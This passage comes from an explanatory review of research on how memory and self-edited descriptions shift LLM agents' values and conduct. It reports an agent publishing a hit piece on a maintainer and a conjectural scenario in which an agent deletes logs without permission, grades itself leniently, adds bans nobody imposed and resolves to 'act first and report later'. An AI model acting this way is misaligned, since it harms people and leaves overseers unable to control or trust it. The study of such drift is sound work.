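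A second test measured how far the meaning of answers from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had moved from the original agent's answers. The edited description alone moved them by 0.153 and 0.130 respectively. With the original description restored and memories present, the distances were 0.149 and 0.145. Tallam warns that the test can't separate a lasting influence of memory from the effect of any change to the context. The second explanation looks more likely. Tallam had supplied the memories, which were 50 fixed questions and answers about software, so they contained nothing from the edited period. They were also brief, and GPT-4o-mini's answers shrank from 1,580 characters to 575 when it had them, even with its original description.

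Tallam plans to add a condition that also clears the memories. A model that keeps nothing between calls must return to its original behaviour in that condition, so a planned comparison with filler text of the same length should be more informative.

### When agents edit their own descriptions

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their stated values directly. It placed 25 characters, all run on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where access to water determined who survived. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, stored as a fixed original and an editable copy. Once a character had stored enough important memories, the model was given both versions and some of those memories, and decided whether to revise the copy.

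Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them against self-deception. One wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The characters didn't copy this idea from the reflection prompt, which never mentioned self-deception. But showing a model its old and current selves side by side may suggest that it should have changed, and the model's training may favour this kind of confession. The runs included no comparison group without assigned personalities, which might have shown whether the model writes such lines anyway.

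Counting new boundaries can also be misleading. In one run at the lowest of the three rates of water loss, the ruthless characters gained a total of nine boundaries. Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases, sorted the rest by content, and found a net gain of one rule that protects others. Survival also affected the results, because characters that died early had no chance to revise anything.

These edits may move characters back towards the model's trained behaviour. In a second set of runs, ruthless characters gained two rules protecting others at each of two settings and none at a third. That would fit such a shift, but only eight of the 75 character histories in those runs included any revision. Ng and colleagues don't treat the edits as evidence of changed values. They propose testing whether an edit predicts what the agent does outside the simulation.

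Such edits can be hard to trace, as an incident outside the laboratory shows. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's post on The Shamblog, reproduces the agent's SOUL.md, which includes the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation to update the file. The agent's anonymous operator didn't know when that line was added or changed.

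The maintainer estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that an operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the agent acted alone, the operator may have written a combative SOUL.md file, or the agent may have made the file combative through a series of edits. The maintainer suspects some of both. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) nevertheless cites the incident as documented personality drift, and barred its own thirteen agents from editing their SOUL.md files. That restriction is a sensible precaution, but the incident doesn't establish that self-editing caused the attack.

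### Why words and conduct need separate measures

An agent's statements about itself are easy to collect but predict its behaviour poorly. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared traits found in agents' actions with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlations had an average strength of 0.11, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically behave on everyday tasks, and their answers only partly matched what they most often did.

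Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measured what agents said they would do and what they did in the same runs. They first asked an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a decision in a regulated field and pushed it to break the rules. Some agents also had a stored persona and memories of three occasions on which they had resisted pressure. Stated commitment scored at least 4 out of 5 in every run, with or without the stored material. Of the runs with stored material, 2.9% to 6.2% ended in a violation, depending on the model.

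The stored material raised compliance from 91.2% to 97.1% in Gemma4-31B and made no clear difference in the other two models. An evaluator who relied on stated commitment would have missed the improvement. But the question was so easy that no model could score much higher or lower, and a more specific one might have worked better. Kang and colleagues also stored the persona and the memories together, so it isn't clear which helped Gemma.

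An agent's conduct can look normal while its stated identity has changed. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent named Paul that began to refer to Paul as someone else. Because of a software fault, the program sent Paul's persona to the model when a session began but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was intact. In experiments that reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong after one or more automated check-ins, compared with none of 20 when the program sent the persona every time.

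Some of the affected agents returned to ordinary conversation when the user objected. When Fraile Navarro then asked 18 of them who was speaking, none identified itself as Paul, while 15 of 17 agents with the persona did. More check-ins didn't make failure more likely, so the failure wasn't a gradual effect of experience. Anyone who suspects that an agent's values have drifted should first check what text the model received.

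Attitudes can pass from one session to the next through notes. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, some agents had to redo adequate work five or six times with no useful explanation. In a political survey afterwards, they questioned the system's legitimacy slightly more, by about 2% to 5% of the scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future sessions, and new agents received the notes but did only light work. Notes from the repetitive job still shifted the new agents' survey answers, although the notes rarely mentioned politics.

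That change is well outside the subject of the note, and it appeared in an agent that never did the repetitive work. But Free Systems describes the follow-up as preliminary and didn't test whether the agents worked any differently. The prompt also asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites comments on working conditions. An agent that records only technical facts might pass on much less.

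None of these studies followed both stated identity and conduct over many sessions of an agent's own work. *ContextEcho* found that some models' personas changed substantially within long coding sessions, mostly in identity and tone, but it didn't test all its models on sessions of their own. MicroVerse comes closest, because it recorded both profiles and actions, but its results don't show whether a new boundary changed what a character did.

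A longer study could save the operations agent's whole record every week and give each copy to fresh sessions with the same unrelated tasks. Some sessions would get the latest notes with the original self-description in SOUL.md, and others the original notes with the latest self-description. If only the latest notes changed the agent's conduct, restoring SOUL.md would do little to undo the change. If the change came only from the latest self-description, the edits to that file would affect conduct more than the experience that led to them.

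### How the distortions could combine

For the operations agent, a change in values would probably need several distortions to act together. The table follows one invented history and separates what researchers have measured from what is conjecture:

| Step | Push | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes logs without asking and grades the job a success | Less asking | Asadolahi and colleagues measured lenient self-grades on factual questions. Leniency about missing permission is conjecture. |
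| It writes "no need to ask before clean-ups" | Less asking | Liang and colleagues measured both the broader notes and the unsafe actions that followed. |
| A restart fails by chance, and it writes "leave restarts to the staff" | More caution | Nakayashiki measured a switch to a worse tool. Giving up a whole kind of job is conjecture. |
| A nightly rewrite merges several jobs into one rule | Depends on the rule | Zhang and colleagues measured overgeneral lessons in puzzles and simulated tasks. A merged rule about permission is conjecture. |
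| Another rewrite adds a ban that nobody imposed | More caution | Chu measured such bans in summaries. Their survival over months is conjecture. |
| "Prefers few questions" becomes "hates questions" | Less asking | Conjecture. |
| The agent adds "I act first and report later" to SOUL.md | Less asking in all its work | Ng and colleagues observed agents editing their profiles. This particular edit is conjecture. |
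| It skips a backup before an unrelated update | A possible sign of changed values | *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift* measured a similar spread from users' traits. A spread from the agent's own edits is conjecture. |

The growing dislike of questions resembles an example in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), in which repeated summaries make a stored preference more intense. The example is only an illustration and isn't based on measurements. Rewriting could just as well make a preference milder, as happened to toxic language in the telephone game.

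Some of these steps have opposite effects, and whether they cancel out depends on how the agent retrieves its notes. A search for "delete logs" may return the note about clean-ups but not the one about restarts, so the agent could become bolder with clean-ups and more cautious with restarts. Suppose it originally did half of each kind of job without consulting anyone, and that the figure rises to 80% for clean-ups and falls to 20% for restarts. The average of the two rates is still 50%, so a single score would not show the large change in behaviour. Even so, two rules about two jobs would explain this change better than a new value.

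If both notes were in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, they could affect the same decision. Given an unfamiliar job, the agent might hesitate between "don't restart servers" and "don't ask before clean-ups", or follow whichever rule seemed more relevant. None of the experiments described here tested conflicting notes.

Notes that favour action may accumulate faster than notes that favour caution, because an agent that keeps deleting logs can record another success every week, while one that avoids restarts has nothing new to record. By the drift arithmetic, even a small surplus of such notes could eventually outweigh the noise if nothing corrected them. A serious data loss or an administrator who read the file would correct some of them.

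The whole sequence is less likely than any one of its steps. If five of the steps were necessary and each had an even chance of following the one before, about 3% of agents would complete all five. A company with a thousand agents could still expect about 30 to do so. The edit to SOUL.md is probably the easiest step to prevent, because an operator can lock the file. But the agent could still store the same rule in its ordinary notes, and in Tallam's first experiment the notes largely prevailed over the description.
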